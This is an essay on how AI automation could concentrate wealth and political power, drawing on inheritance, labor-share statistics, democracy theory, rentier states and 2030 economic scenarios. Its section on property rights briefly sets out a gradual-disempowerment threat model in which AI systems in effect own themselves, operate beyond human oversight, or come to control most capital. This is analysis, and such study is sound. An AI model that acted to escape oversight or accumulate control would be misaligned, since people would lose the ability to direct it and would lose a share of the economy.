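Trammell and Patel think families will try harder to restrict what their heirs can spend, because descendants could not rebuild a spent fortune from wages. A trust can already pay income to descendants without letting them spend the underlying wealth quickly. Until one or two centuries ago, most Western countries also had fee tails, which kept land within a family by law. AI might strengthen such arrangements, because it may be easier to commit an AI system to a fixed policy than to commit a human trustee to one.

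Charitable foundations could grow for the same reason. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year. A foundation that spends only the minimum stays the same size if it earns 5 percent a year, but grows by 15 percent a year if it earns 20 percent. Its wealth would stay concentrated, although the benefits might go to people outside the family that set it up.

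It is less clear whether most rich people want to build a dynasty. Trammell and Patel cite research by Kopczuk and Lupton (2007) suggesting that around half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. People who leave money for this reason care more about their own consumption than about their heirs' wealth, so their fortunes should grow more slowly over the generations than a dynasty's. This makes the typical rich family's wealth more likely to disperse. It does less to limit concentration overall, because wealth could still concentrate if only a few determined dynasties grew theirs faster than everyone else.

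Most young people today begin with little and catch up with the old by saving part of their wages. They live on those savings in retirement, and the savings also finance equipment that makes the next generation's work more productive. Without significant wages, the young would depend on how much their parents gave them and when. If a family fortune grows by 9 percent a year, a child who inherits it at 60 receives 176 times what it was worth when the child was born, but may have had almost no income before then. Parents could avoid this by giving their children money earlier, and Trammell and Patel think they might. That would narrow the gap between old and young within rich families, but it wouldn't help children whose parents have no capital.

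Parents now pass on advantages through knowledge, culture and genes as well as money. If skills no longer earned anything, a child's eventual wealth would depend on how much the parents had per child and what fraction they passed on. Talented children from poor families would have no way to become rich, while children from rich families would probably stay rich whatever their ability.

### The professional class

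Many affluent families have both high salaries and substantial investments. In *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026), Branko Milanović and Nils Gilman call people "homoploutic", meaning rich in both labor and capital, if they are in the top tenth by labor income, by capital income and by total income. About 3 percent of Americans qualify, compared with less than 1 percent of Mexicans. The American share has risen steadily since the early 1980s, while income inequality has also risen and children have become less likely to move up from their parents' position.

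Having both a salary and investments protects these families, because the salary makes up for a bad year in the stock market and the investments make up for a lost job. Milanović and Gilman believe AI is about to test this protection by changing the relationship between capital and labor. According to the essay's Italian translation, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), these families receive about $20,500 per person a year from capital, or $82,000 for a family of four. The top 1 percent of capital owners receive nearly $100,000 per person, or about $400,000 for a family of four.

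The loss of wages could split the present upper class. Suppose both families spend $150,000 a year and their salaries disappear. The richer family can still save $250,000 a year, while the professional family must sell investments to cover a shortfall of $68,000 a year. At a return of 5 percent, the professional family would run out of money in about 16 years. If automation raised the return to 10 percent, the same investments would earn about $164,000 a year, and the family could live on them indefinitely. The outcome for professional families therefore depends heavily on whether returns rise before salaries fall.

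In the meantime, AI may make careers more equal. Andrew Leigh's *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (2026) describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors. An AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent on average and by around 30 percent among less experienced and less skilled agents. In a separate randomized experiment, access to AI closed about three quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers.

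AI could help people without a good education compete for better jobs. But if anyone can do a job well with AI, employers have less reason to pay extra for it. A high salary is how most people without inherited wealth come to own capital, so wage gaps could shrink while it becomes harder for workers to acquire capital.

### Catch-up between countries

Poor countries, like young workers, have relied on their labor to catch up, and full automation would end that advantage. Trammell and Patel credit this point to Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2021). A country with a tenth of a rich country's income per person catches up in about 80 years if it grows by 5 percent a year and the rich country grows by 2 percent. If both countries instead live off capital, save the same fraction and earn the same return, the poorer one stays at a tenth forever. Inequality between them would become self-reinforcing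 if the richer country saved a larger fraction or earned a higher return.

Some poor countries could lose their usual route to growth well before full automation. Leigh warns that cheap AI expertise threatens India and the Philippines, which export services such as customer support. Valuable minerals would help only the countries whose residents own them, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

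In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht extends the worry to rich countries that do not develop the most advanced AI. The United States can tax or regulate the leading AI companies, while other countries may not even be able to buy their best products. When Anthropic released its Claude Mythos 5 model to selected users in April 2026, the initial list included no firms or governments outside the United States. By late May, a handful of American firms had used the most capable model for two months before anyone else.

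A constant lag does not compound by itself, though Leicht thinks the effects of a permanent two-month lag could quickly do so. If every economy grew by 30 percent a year, a country two months behind would be about 4 percent poorer than the leader, and would stay so. The gap widens only if the lag gets longer. Leicht gives two reasons to expect this: capable models help to build better ones, and revenue pays for more computing power. If the lag grew to two years, the follower would be 41 percent poorer. Its people could still be much better off than today, and Leicht expects countries on the periphery to keep growing in absolute terms.

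Investment from abroad could bring the machines to poorer countries, but the income from them would go to the foreign owners. Wossnig simulates a country that pays a foreign company for AI. The payments include a profit above the ordinary return on capital, assumed to be worth about 13 percent of the country's output each year. The company uses this profit to buy local assets and, if the government does not tax it, ends up with about 70 percent of the country's capital. That share could be lower if the company could spend the money on the country's exports, but in this version of the model it has to reinvest everything there. If the profit took a growing share of output as automation advanced, which Wossnig considers more likely than a constant share, the company could end up with almost all of the country's capital.

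Wealth inequality within that country is lower than if its own residents owned the AI (a Gini of 0.54 instead of 0.60), because the people who gain the most live elsewhere. National statistics could therefore show wealth becoming more equal among residents while foreigners came to own most of the country's capital.

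## Whether political power makes the concentration last

A government can stop large fortunes from growing faster than everyone else's wealth by taxing them. If one group's wealth grows by 9 percent a year and everyone else's by 4 percent, an annual tax of 5 percent on the first group's wealth removes the difference. Anyone who expects wealth to keep concentrating therefore has to explain why governments would not impose such a tax.

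The usual explanation for why concentrated wealth lasts is that rich people influence what governments do. Ordinary people have influence too, partly because the state and its richest citizens need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Automation reduces that need, so owners of capital can block redistribution more easily and steer technology to benefit themselves, which makes them richer and more influential.

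In his October 2026 essay, Krugman argues that a falling labor share "accelerates the downward spiral of the country into oligarchy" because a small class of extremely wealthy people already dominates American finance and politics. He thinks the problem would be smaller if all owners of capital were alike.

### Why elites share power

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that rich elites gave poorer people the vote because the elites feared revolution and could not make believable promises.

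Suppose workers can threaten a revolution in only one year out of ten, and would gain 30 over the decade if it succeeded. The elite can afford to pay them at most 10 in the year of the threat. It could promise 4 in each of the other years, but workers would not believe it, because the elite could stop paying once the threat had passed. With the vote, workers can make the state pay 4 every year, or 40 in total, so they no longer gain by revolting.

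The elite can also use force, and it does so when it would lose less from repression than from democracy. Automation could make repression more likely. A strike does little harm to an employer who can use machines instead, and a robotic army would remove the risk that soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. The elite would also lose more from democracy if nearly all income came from capital, since voters would have more to redistribute.

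Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, argues that democracy spread with industrialization, which made workers valuable, and that automation could reverse this. He thinks dictatorship will more likely than not become the usual form of government again. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also describes a future in which AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk (unlikely but very bad).

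Ordinary people could lose influence without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that governments depend on people to pay taxes, to staff the police and army, and to write and apply the law. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens, and if its security forces are automated, it also has less reason to fear that soldiers will disobey. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems for advice on what to do and even on what the law was.

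Companies that profit from replacing people could use those profits to shape policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues note that human labor carries income taxes, social security contributions and safety rules, while AI carries few equivalent costs. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year, of which $10,000 is tax, and a machine that does the same job costs $45,000. The employer chooses the machine, although the worker uses fewer resources, costing only $40,000 before tax. Owners who lobby to keep this tax difference speed up automation and increase their own share of income.

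*The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies look after people because people bring in revenue or can threaten their hold on power, and that automation could remove this incentive. A preference for human workers wouldn't restore it. Parents may well want human teachers for their children, but a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has little reason to pay for the schools.

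Drago and Laine also give an ancient example of technology changing who holds power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and this elite dominated the battlefield from chariots. Iron later made it possible to arm a large part of the population. Power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist such incentives, but expect incentives to matter more in the long run.

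### How a temporary shock could have a permanent effect

If wealth buys lower taxes, the same economy can settle at two different levels of inequality. The numbers in this illustration are invented. Before tax, the wealth of a small group of large owners grows 4 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. The government taxes the large owners' wealth each year and gives the money to the rest of the population, who save it. The tax rate that keeps the large owners' share of wealth constant is

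tax needed = 4% × (1 − large owners' share)

The rate is lower at high shares because a group that already owns nearly everything has little left to gain.

Now suppose the large owners tolerate a 2 percent tax as long as they own no more than 60 percent of all wealth. As their share rises from 60 to 80 percent, their influence steadily lowers the rate to 0.4 percent, where it stays if their share rises further.

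| Large owners' share of wealth | Actual tax | Tax needed to keep the share constant | What happens to the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.0% | 2.4% | Rises |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% | Stays, and returns here after small shocks |
| 60% | 2.0% | 1.6% | Falls |
| 70% | 1.2% | 1.2% | Tipping point |
| 80% | 0.4% | 0.8% | Rises |
| 90% | 0.4% | 0.4% | Stays, and returns here after small shocks |

An AI boom that lifts the share from 50 to 65 percent has no lasting effect, because the tax is still high enough to bring the share back down. A boom that lifts it to 75 percent takes the economy past the tipping point, where inequality becomes self-reinforcing. The share then keeps rising toward 90 percent even after the boom has ended, and it stays near that level.

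The share takes about 43 years to rise from 75 to 85 percent, which leaves time for opponents to organize. To bring the share from 90 percent back below the tipping point, a government would have to restore the 2 percent tax and keep it for about 22 years, against the wishes of people who owned most of the country.

Automation could also remove the low-inequality state. If it widened the difference in growth rates from 4 to 6 percentage points, even a 2 percent tax would not stop the share from rising past 60 percent, and the share would reach about 93 percent without any temporary shock.

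The effects of automation depend partly on how unequal an economy already is. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, contrasts the present with the 1950s and 1960s, when American income and wealth were distributed much more equally. He expects today's inequality of wealth and political power to make the effects of AI worse.

The result also depends on how much political influence wealth gives its owners. If the large owners could not push the tax below 1.5 percent, the high-inequality state would not exist, and the share would return to 50 percent after any boom.

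### Whether rich people get the policies they want

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known American evidence in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes and checked whether each change took place within four years. They estimated how much the outcome depended on the views of people in the middle of the income distribution, people at the 90th percentile, and interest groups. Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) reprints the estimates.

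| Whose preferences | Effect on policy, considered alone | Effect on policy, considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Median-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy and get what they want mainly when affluent people want it too.

Bashir replies that Gilens and Page's method can't reliably separate the influence of the median citizen from that of the affluent, because the two groups usually agree. The correlation between their preferences is 0.78 even after Gilens and Page correct for survey error. Bashir simulated data in which the median citizen's true effect was about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In more than 20 percent of trials, the method still produced an estimate of essentially zero for the median citizen. Gilens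 has rejected this criticism as misplaced.

Bashir also looked at the 185 cases in which the two groups were on opposite sides. Median-income citizens got their way in 47 percent of them. One might have expected them to win more than half, because they were more likely than affluent citizens to want no change, and two thirds of all the proposed changes failed. A political system that favors the status quo would also put them at a disadvantage under automation, when they would need new laws to share in the income from capital.

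*Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (Elkjær and Klitgaard, 2021) reviews 1,163 estimates from 25 studies of the United States and other democracies. Together, the estimates suggest that policy reflects the preferences of rich people more than those of others. The difference is much larger in studies that consider several income groups at once, as Gilens and Page did, than in studies that consider each separately.

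The review gives less support to the idea that money is the cause. If rich people bought policies, the differences should be largest on economic issues, which rich people care about most, and in the United States, where private donors pay for campaigns. Elkjær and Klitgaard find no significant variation between policy areas, and the differences are smaller in the United States than elsewhere. Richer people also vote more and know more about politics, which could explain part of the pattern.

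All this research compares the middle class with the comfortably affluent. A household at the 90th percentile might be that of a dentist or a senior engineer, so we can infer little from it about the influence of someone who owns a large part of an AI company. Unequal influence is likely given the evidence, but we can't tell from it whether that influence grows fast enough with wealth to create a tipping point.

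### Whether the vote is enough

People who lose their jobs can still vote, and their votes can help protect their income. Most retired people do no paid work, yet politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. But retirees earned those pensions by working, and they have allies among workers who expect to retire one day. If hardly anyone worked, people without jobs would have few such allies.

VoxEU's *Can democracy help with inequality?* describes how Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues classified 184 countries as democratic or not in each year from 1960 to 2010, and followed taxes and inequality after a country's status changed. In the long run, democracy raised tax revenue as a share of national output by about 16 percent, according to Naked Capitalism's 2014 reprint of the column. A country that collected 20 percent of output in taxes would end up collecting about 23 percent.

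Democracy had a much weaker effect on inequality than on tax revenue, and the effect on inequality disappeared in many versions of the analysis. Poor data on inequality may be part of the reason. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that inequality tends to rise after democratization if land ownership is very unequal, or if the middle class is not much richer than the poor.

Acemoglu and Robinson offer one explanation in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008). They distinguish the power people have by law, such as votes, from the power they get through money, organization or force. If a reform would cost ten landowners $1 million each, the landowners have a strong reason to spend money to stop it, while a million workers who would gain $10 each have little reason to spend anything.

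In the model, when workers win the vote, the landowners spend more to offset the workers' new power. In the simplest version they offset it completely, so economic policy favors them as often under democracy as under dictatorship. Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is the American South after the Civil War. Slavery ended and Black men gained the vote, but the planters kept their land. White elites then used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote away, and the planters kept a supply of cheap labor.

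This is a serious problem for the view that votes alone will protect people after automation. Concentrated ownership makes it easier for a few people to coordinate and gives each of them more to defend. But the complete offset comes from one simple model, and taxes rise after democratization, which is evidence that voters get at least some of what they want.

### Whether redistribution becomes easier

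Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to do less economic harm once income no longer depends on effort. Today a high tax may discourage people from working hard or starting companies, a problem that disappears if machines do all the work. They also expect voters to see inherited capital income as less deserved than wages, and so to be more willing to tax it.

These are good reasons for voters to want higher taxes, but they also give owners more reason to resist. Suppose voters today stop at a tax of 30 percent because a higher one would shrink the economy. If higher taxes no longer did that, they might vote for 80 percent. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, an elite that expects to lose more under democracy will spend more to prevent it.

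The danger doesn't disappear entirely, either. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that taxing capital discourages saving, and that in an economy driven by capital, less saving means slower growth for good. Suppose capital earns 10 percent and owners save 80 percent of their income, so their wealth grows by 8 percent a year. A tax that takes a fifth of their income and pays for other people's consumption cuts this to 6.4 percent. (Owners might also move their capital to countries with lower taxes.)

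Faster growth could make a modest amount of redistribution easier to accept. If total income grew tenfold, redistributing a tenth of it would provide as much as the whole country earns today, and owners would keep the rest. That would protect people from poverty but do little to limit the concentration of wealth. Drago and Laine doubt that abundance alone would lead to such redistribution, because neither greed nor competition between states has a natural limit. A country that taxed its AI companies to support its people might fear falling behind one that did not.

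### War and the fall in inequality

Inequality fell sharply in most rich countries between 1914 and the 1970s, and the need for soldiers may be one reason. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compare taxes in twenty countries over two centuries. They find that neither extending the vote nor high inequality was enough to produce heavy taxes on the rich. The largest increases came in countries that fought the world wars with mass armies. The top American income tax rate, for example, rose from 7 percent in 1913 to 77 percent in 1918.

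Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to an argument about fairness. Governments were forcing young men to risk their lives while many owners of capital stayed home and profited from the war. Politicians could therefore say that the state should conscript wealth as well as labor.

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that only mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and deadly epidemics have ever greatly reduced inequality. In Japan, for example, the richest 1 percent's share of reported income fell from 19.9 percent in 1938 to 6.4 percent in 1945, as war destroyed capital and the government controlled wages, rents and dividends.

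If this is right, automation removes one of the main reasons the rich accepted high taxes, because robotic armies need few conscripts. Voters might find another argument about fairness, for instance that AI companies built their products from everyone's writing, but it is hard to say whether that would be as persuasive as the deaths of a million soldiers.

War was probably not the only route to equality. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet by 1980 it was one of the most equal countries. British wages also began to catch up with productivity in the 1840s, without a mass war and before most working men could vote. But that recovery relied on scarce labor, and full automation would end that scarcity.

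The wars look like the shock in the illustration but in the opposite direction, since they moved several countries from high inequality to low. The effects lasted for decades. The top American tax rate was still 91 percent in the early 1960s but fell to 28 percent by 1988, and the top 1 percent's share of income doubled between 1980 and 2012. An economy in a stable state of low inequality should have stayed there unless something else changed, such as the return on capital. The century is therefore good evidence that a temporary shock can affect inequality for a generation or two, but only weak evidence for two stable states.

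### States that live off oil

Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live off rents, the income from owning a scarce resource such as oil. Drago and Laine estimate that oil provides about 75 percent of government revenue in Saudi Arabia and about 30 percent in Norway. Taxes on companies provided 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching for AI to push that share toward the share oil provides in the oil states.

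The record of these states is mixed. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, one of the fastest declines in the world, according to *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023). These figures contradict *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI models and lists Oman, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia among countries where most people live in abject poverty despite the oil.

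Eibl and Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat for decades. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle took most of the money. Infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people remained extremely poor.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced an organized mass movement that wanted to overthrow them and used oil money to win over its supporters. To test the idea more widely, Eibl and Hertog compared oil-rich countries that faced such a movement with a weighted average of similar countries that did not. Over the following 15 years, secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher in the threatened countries, and access to health care and education was more equal.

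Only nine threatened countries had enough data for the estimate of secondary enrollment, so its exact size is uncertain. The explanation is more convincing because Eibl and Hertog find no similar gain in oil-poor countries, whose rulers could not afford it, or in oil-rich countries where the movement wanted to break away rather than take over the government.

These results support another of Trammell and Patel's replies, that people can have power without being useful as workers. They write that real power may mean being "necessary for production" or "sufficient for destruction". Oman's rulers could pump oil without their subjects' labor but still needed them not to revolt. Trammell and Patel think a society could deliberately preserve this kind of power, much as people who no longer do physical work go to the gym to stay fit.

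Drago and Laine doubt that threats of revolt would work against a government with advanced AI, because it could detect nearly every plot and defeat an armed uprising with cheap autonomous drones. They also warn that a regime can take back its concessions once the threat has passed. Eibl and Hertog think concessions are more likely to last, because people defend welfare programs once they have them. But they also find that threatened rulers increased repression along with welfare spending.

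Concessions might also work less well against the threats Trammell and Patel have in mind, such as biological weapons, which AI could put within reach of many more people. Oman's rulers could weaken a mass movement by improving life for most of the population, but a government can't satisfy every individual who might release a virus. It would be more likely to respond by increasing surveillance than by building schools.

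Democracy may be a safer protection if it is established before the wealth arrives. Norway was a stable democracy with an efficient and honest civil service when it found oil. Its national fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. Drago and Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, where nearly three quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite enormous mineral wealth.

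In a comment on *The Intelligence Curse*, a reader fairly objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much. Drago and Laine have better evidence in a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that existing democracies have a good chance of surviving a shift in government revenue from wages to AI. The finding is less reassuring if AI also automates the army and the civil service, because oil never did that.

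Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that a government can prevent violent conflict by giving away a large part of an oil windfall, but can trigger it by giving away a small part. Direct payments to people prevent conflict best. If AI income works the same way, owners who shared a little of it to prevent unrest might cause more unrest than if they had shared nothing.

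### Whether property rights would survive

Models of capital accumulation usually assume that owners keep whatever they do not spend, lose or pay in tax. Critics object that this assumption takes the political order for granted. A share in a robot factory is valuable only as long as courts recognize it and someone has enough force to carry out their rulings. Extreme inequality and automated armies could change both within a few years, whereas the models project fortunes over a century or more.

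Even a small annual risk of confiscation matters over a century. If a family has a 1 percent chance each year of having its fortune confiscated, its chance of keeping it for 100 years is about 37 percent. At 2 percent a year, the chance is about 13 percent.

Confiscation could reduce or increase inequality, depending on who gets the property. Voters who took over the largest AI companies might spread the ownership among everyone. A ruler who controlled the robotic army could instead take the companies, as the president's circle in Equatorial Guinea took the oil money, and wealth would then be even more concentrated than before. In that case, being close to the ruler would matter more than having owned shares when full automation arrived.

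AI systems could also end up owning the property. Kulveit and colleagues think some AI systems may in effect own themselves, and that the rest may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee. AI systems could end up as owners even if every system followed its instructions. For example, a billionaire might leave a fortune to a foundation that AI systems run, with orders to explore space and reinvest all its profits. If the foundation grew faster than the rest of the economy, it would eventually own most of the world's capital, and no person would receive the income from it.

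## What current data and forecasts show

The US government's main measure of labor's share of income, which covers businesses outside farming, was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). A broader measure from the Commerce Department is also at a low. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of national income.

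Unemployment was only 4.2 percent in June 2026, so labor's share of income can fall even when the job market is healthy. So far, there is little evidence that AI is causing the fall.

### Why labor's share fell

The labor share depends on pay, productivity and prices:

labor share = (hourly pay ÷ output per hour) ÷ price of output

The part in brackets is the unit labor cost, or what firms pay workers per unit of output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that hourly pay in American businesses, including benefits, rose 3.6 percent over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Output per hour rose 2.1 percent, so unit labor costs rose about 1.4 percent. The price of output rose faster, by 4.7 percent, and labor's share therefore fell by about 3 percent, or 1.7 percentage points.

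Rapid automation would usually make productivity grow faster than normal, but productivity grew at about its post-1947 average rate. Labor's share fell because firms' prices rose much faster than their labor costs. Automation could still be a cause, since machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers can lower labor's share without raising productivity much. But pay may catch up with prices over the next few years, so the latest drop is weak evidence of a lasting shift.

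Productivity then grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, while unit labor costs fell 0.7 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Unless prices also fell, labor's share fell again. But quarterly figures are volatile, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* shows that growth over the whole year was still ordinary.

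Revisions are another reason not to read much into a single quarter. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put labor's share at 53.8 percent for the end of 2025, then a record low. Indeed Hiring Lab reported the next quarter's figure, 54.1 percent, as a record low too. Both can be right only if the Bureau had revised the earlier figure upward.

### What counts as labor's share

The measures also differ in how they treat self-employment income. The Commerce Department's figure counts only employees' pay as labor income, so it leaves out everything a self-employed plumber earns. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. If the plumber makes $100,000 in 2,000 hours and employees earn $35 an hour, the Bureau counts $70,000 as labor income and the rest as capital income.

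Housing affects the broader measure because national income includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, and almost none of it goes to workers. If businesses produce 90 and pay workers 54, and this rent adds 10 to national income, labor's share is 54 percent. If the rent rises to 14, the share falls to 52 percent, even though businesses produce and pay the same amounts as before. The Bureau's measure leaves out owner-occupied housing and is also at a record low, so housing cannot explain the whole decline.

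Depreciation can make the decline in labor's share of income look larger than it is. Suppose an economy produces 100, pays workers 55 and uses 15 to replace worn-out equipment. Labor receives 55 percent of gross output but about 65 percent of what remains after depreciation. If wages fall to 53 and depreciation rises to 19, labor's gross share falls by two points while its net share rises slightly. The gap between the two measures matters for AI because data centers replace their chips so often.

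Economists also dispute how much of the decline in labor's share comes from markups, the amounts by which prices exceed costs. If a firm pays 60 percent of its revenue to workers and raises its prices by 5 percent without losing sales, labor's share falls to 57 percent without any automation. Such profits are hard to separate from the ordinary return on capital because both appear in the accounts as income that doesn't go to workers. The cause affects how long the decline will last, since new competitors could reduce markups but could not undo automation. It matters less for wealth, because markups concentrate wealth much as automation does in the model by Moll and colleagues.

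A long decline in labor's share would not prove that it will stay low. The American share had been falling for decades before generative AI, and the British share recovered around 1900 after a slump lasting most of a century. To tell a lasting change from a slow transition, we would need to see whether the share stays low after investment has caught up with the new technology.

### Jobs and early careers

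Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his finding that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose jobs include many tasks that Anthropic's model Claude automates, compared with workers in less exposed jobs. There were roughly as many job openings as unemployed workers. McCrory does not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.

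McCrory also reports that hiring of young people has slowed in the most exposed jobs. In an earlier study for Anthropic, he and Maxim Massenkoff found suggestive evidence of the same slowdown, but no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers since late 2022.

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They found that after generative AI spread, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to other workers (summarized in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). Older workers in the same occupations saw little effect.

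This is compatible with McCrory's finding. Unemployment statistics assign people to an occupation by their last job, so a graduate who can't find a first job as a programmer and works in a café instead never counts as an unemployed programmer. The group is also small. If a fifth of all jobs were highly exposed and people aged 22 to 25 held 8 percent of them, a 13 percent drop would affect about 0.2 percent of the workforce. National unemployment would hardly change even if all of them stayed out of work.

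It is less clear that AI caused the drop. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found similar declines among young workers in Denmark, but they were not strongly linked to whether a worker's employer had adopted generative AI. Brookings points out that occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways. For instance, employers hired too many people in some of them during the pandemic, and some are easier to do remotely. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab and her co-authors found that the overall mix of occupations has stayed broadly stable.

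Employment in highly exposed sectors has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen, according to a 2026 study by Davis cited by Karger and colleagues. Firms may be keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. If so, the early pattern resembles the model by Asriyan and colleagues, in which automating junior work eventually leaves too few experienced workers.

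These results come from an early stage of AI adoption. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, describes adoption as faster than before but uneven, and Census Bureau surveys found that only 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025. I am more confident in the slowdown in young people's hiring, which appears in several data sets, than in any explanation for it.

### Who owns the gains

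Wealth can become more concentrated even if nobody loses a job. The richest tenth of Americans held 71.2 percent of household wealth in 2023 by the measure Karger and colleagues use. Estimates vary a good deal with the source and method, and Barr's figure was 59 percent. Stock ownership is even more concentrated, with the richest tenth owning 93 percent of households' publicly traded stock, according to figures Trammell and Patel cite.

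Suppose stocks make up 30 percent of household wealth and their price doubles because investors expect large profits from AI. The richest tenth's share of wealth would rise from about 71 to 76 percent, even if everyone kept the same job, home and savings. A crash could reverse this, so a rise during a stock market boom wouldn't prove that the concentration was permanent.

The longer record shows no sign so far that inequality is reinforcing itself. The top tenth's share rose from 62.7 percent in 1985 to 73.2 percent in 2013 and 2014, then slipped slightly. But the top tenth is such a broad group that its combined share might hardly change if the owners of a few AI companies pulled away from the rest of it.

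### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic's research institute published in September 2026, models the American economy up to 2030. It treats the economy as a large collection of tasks, as Acemoglu and Restrepo do. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ about 62 percent of workers. AI can help a worker with a task or take the task over. People who lose cognitive jobs look for work mainly in other occupations, such as construction or care, and may take a long time to find it.

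The productivity gain is approximately

labor share × tasks AI can affect × how often people use it × gain per use

In the middle scenario, this is 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. (The 0.45 is a logarithm, equivalent to AI making each of those tasks about 57 percent more productive.) If capital supply were perfectly elastic, workers would receive the whole gain and wages would rise by 5.5 percent. Korinek and colleagues assume a weaker response, in which capital grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in its rental price. Capital owners then keep part of the gain, and the average wage rises by about 2 percent.

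| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done by or with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
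| Capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Total labor income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because workers get 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger, which equals about 60 percent of output without AI. Electricians and nursing aides gain roughly what office workers lose, and the whole increase in output goes to owners of capital.

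Korinek and colleagues also run the scenarios under other assumptions, two of which bear on the transition objection. The first is that capital supply is perfectly elastic, as if investment had already caught up. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is then 30 percent higher than without AI, instead of 10 percent higher, but labor's share is only 49 percent instead of 45, still far below 60.

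In the second run, wages for cognitive work adjust immediately, falling by 42 percent. Unemployment among all workers is only 3.1 percent, lower than it would be without AI. Labor's share of income is still about 45 percent. The unemployment rate could therefore make the job market look excellent during the largest shift of income from workers to owners in American history.

The three scenarios have no probabilities attached. They start from the same mid-2026 data and hardly differ until after 2027, so McCrory's finding that AI has had little effect so far fits the extreme scenario as well as the modest one.

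The model leaves out advanced robots, politics and recessions, all of which would matter for inequality. It also doesn't track who owns the capital, so it can show income shifting to owners but not wealth becoming more concentrated among them. It assumes that people who change occupation immediately earn the full wage in their new one, which understates their losses. Korinek and colleagues add that linking the return on capital to economic growth could raise that return substantially.

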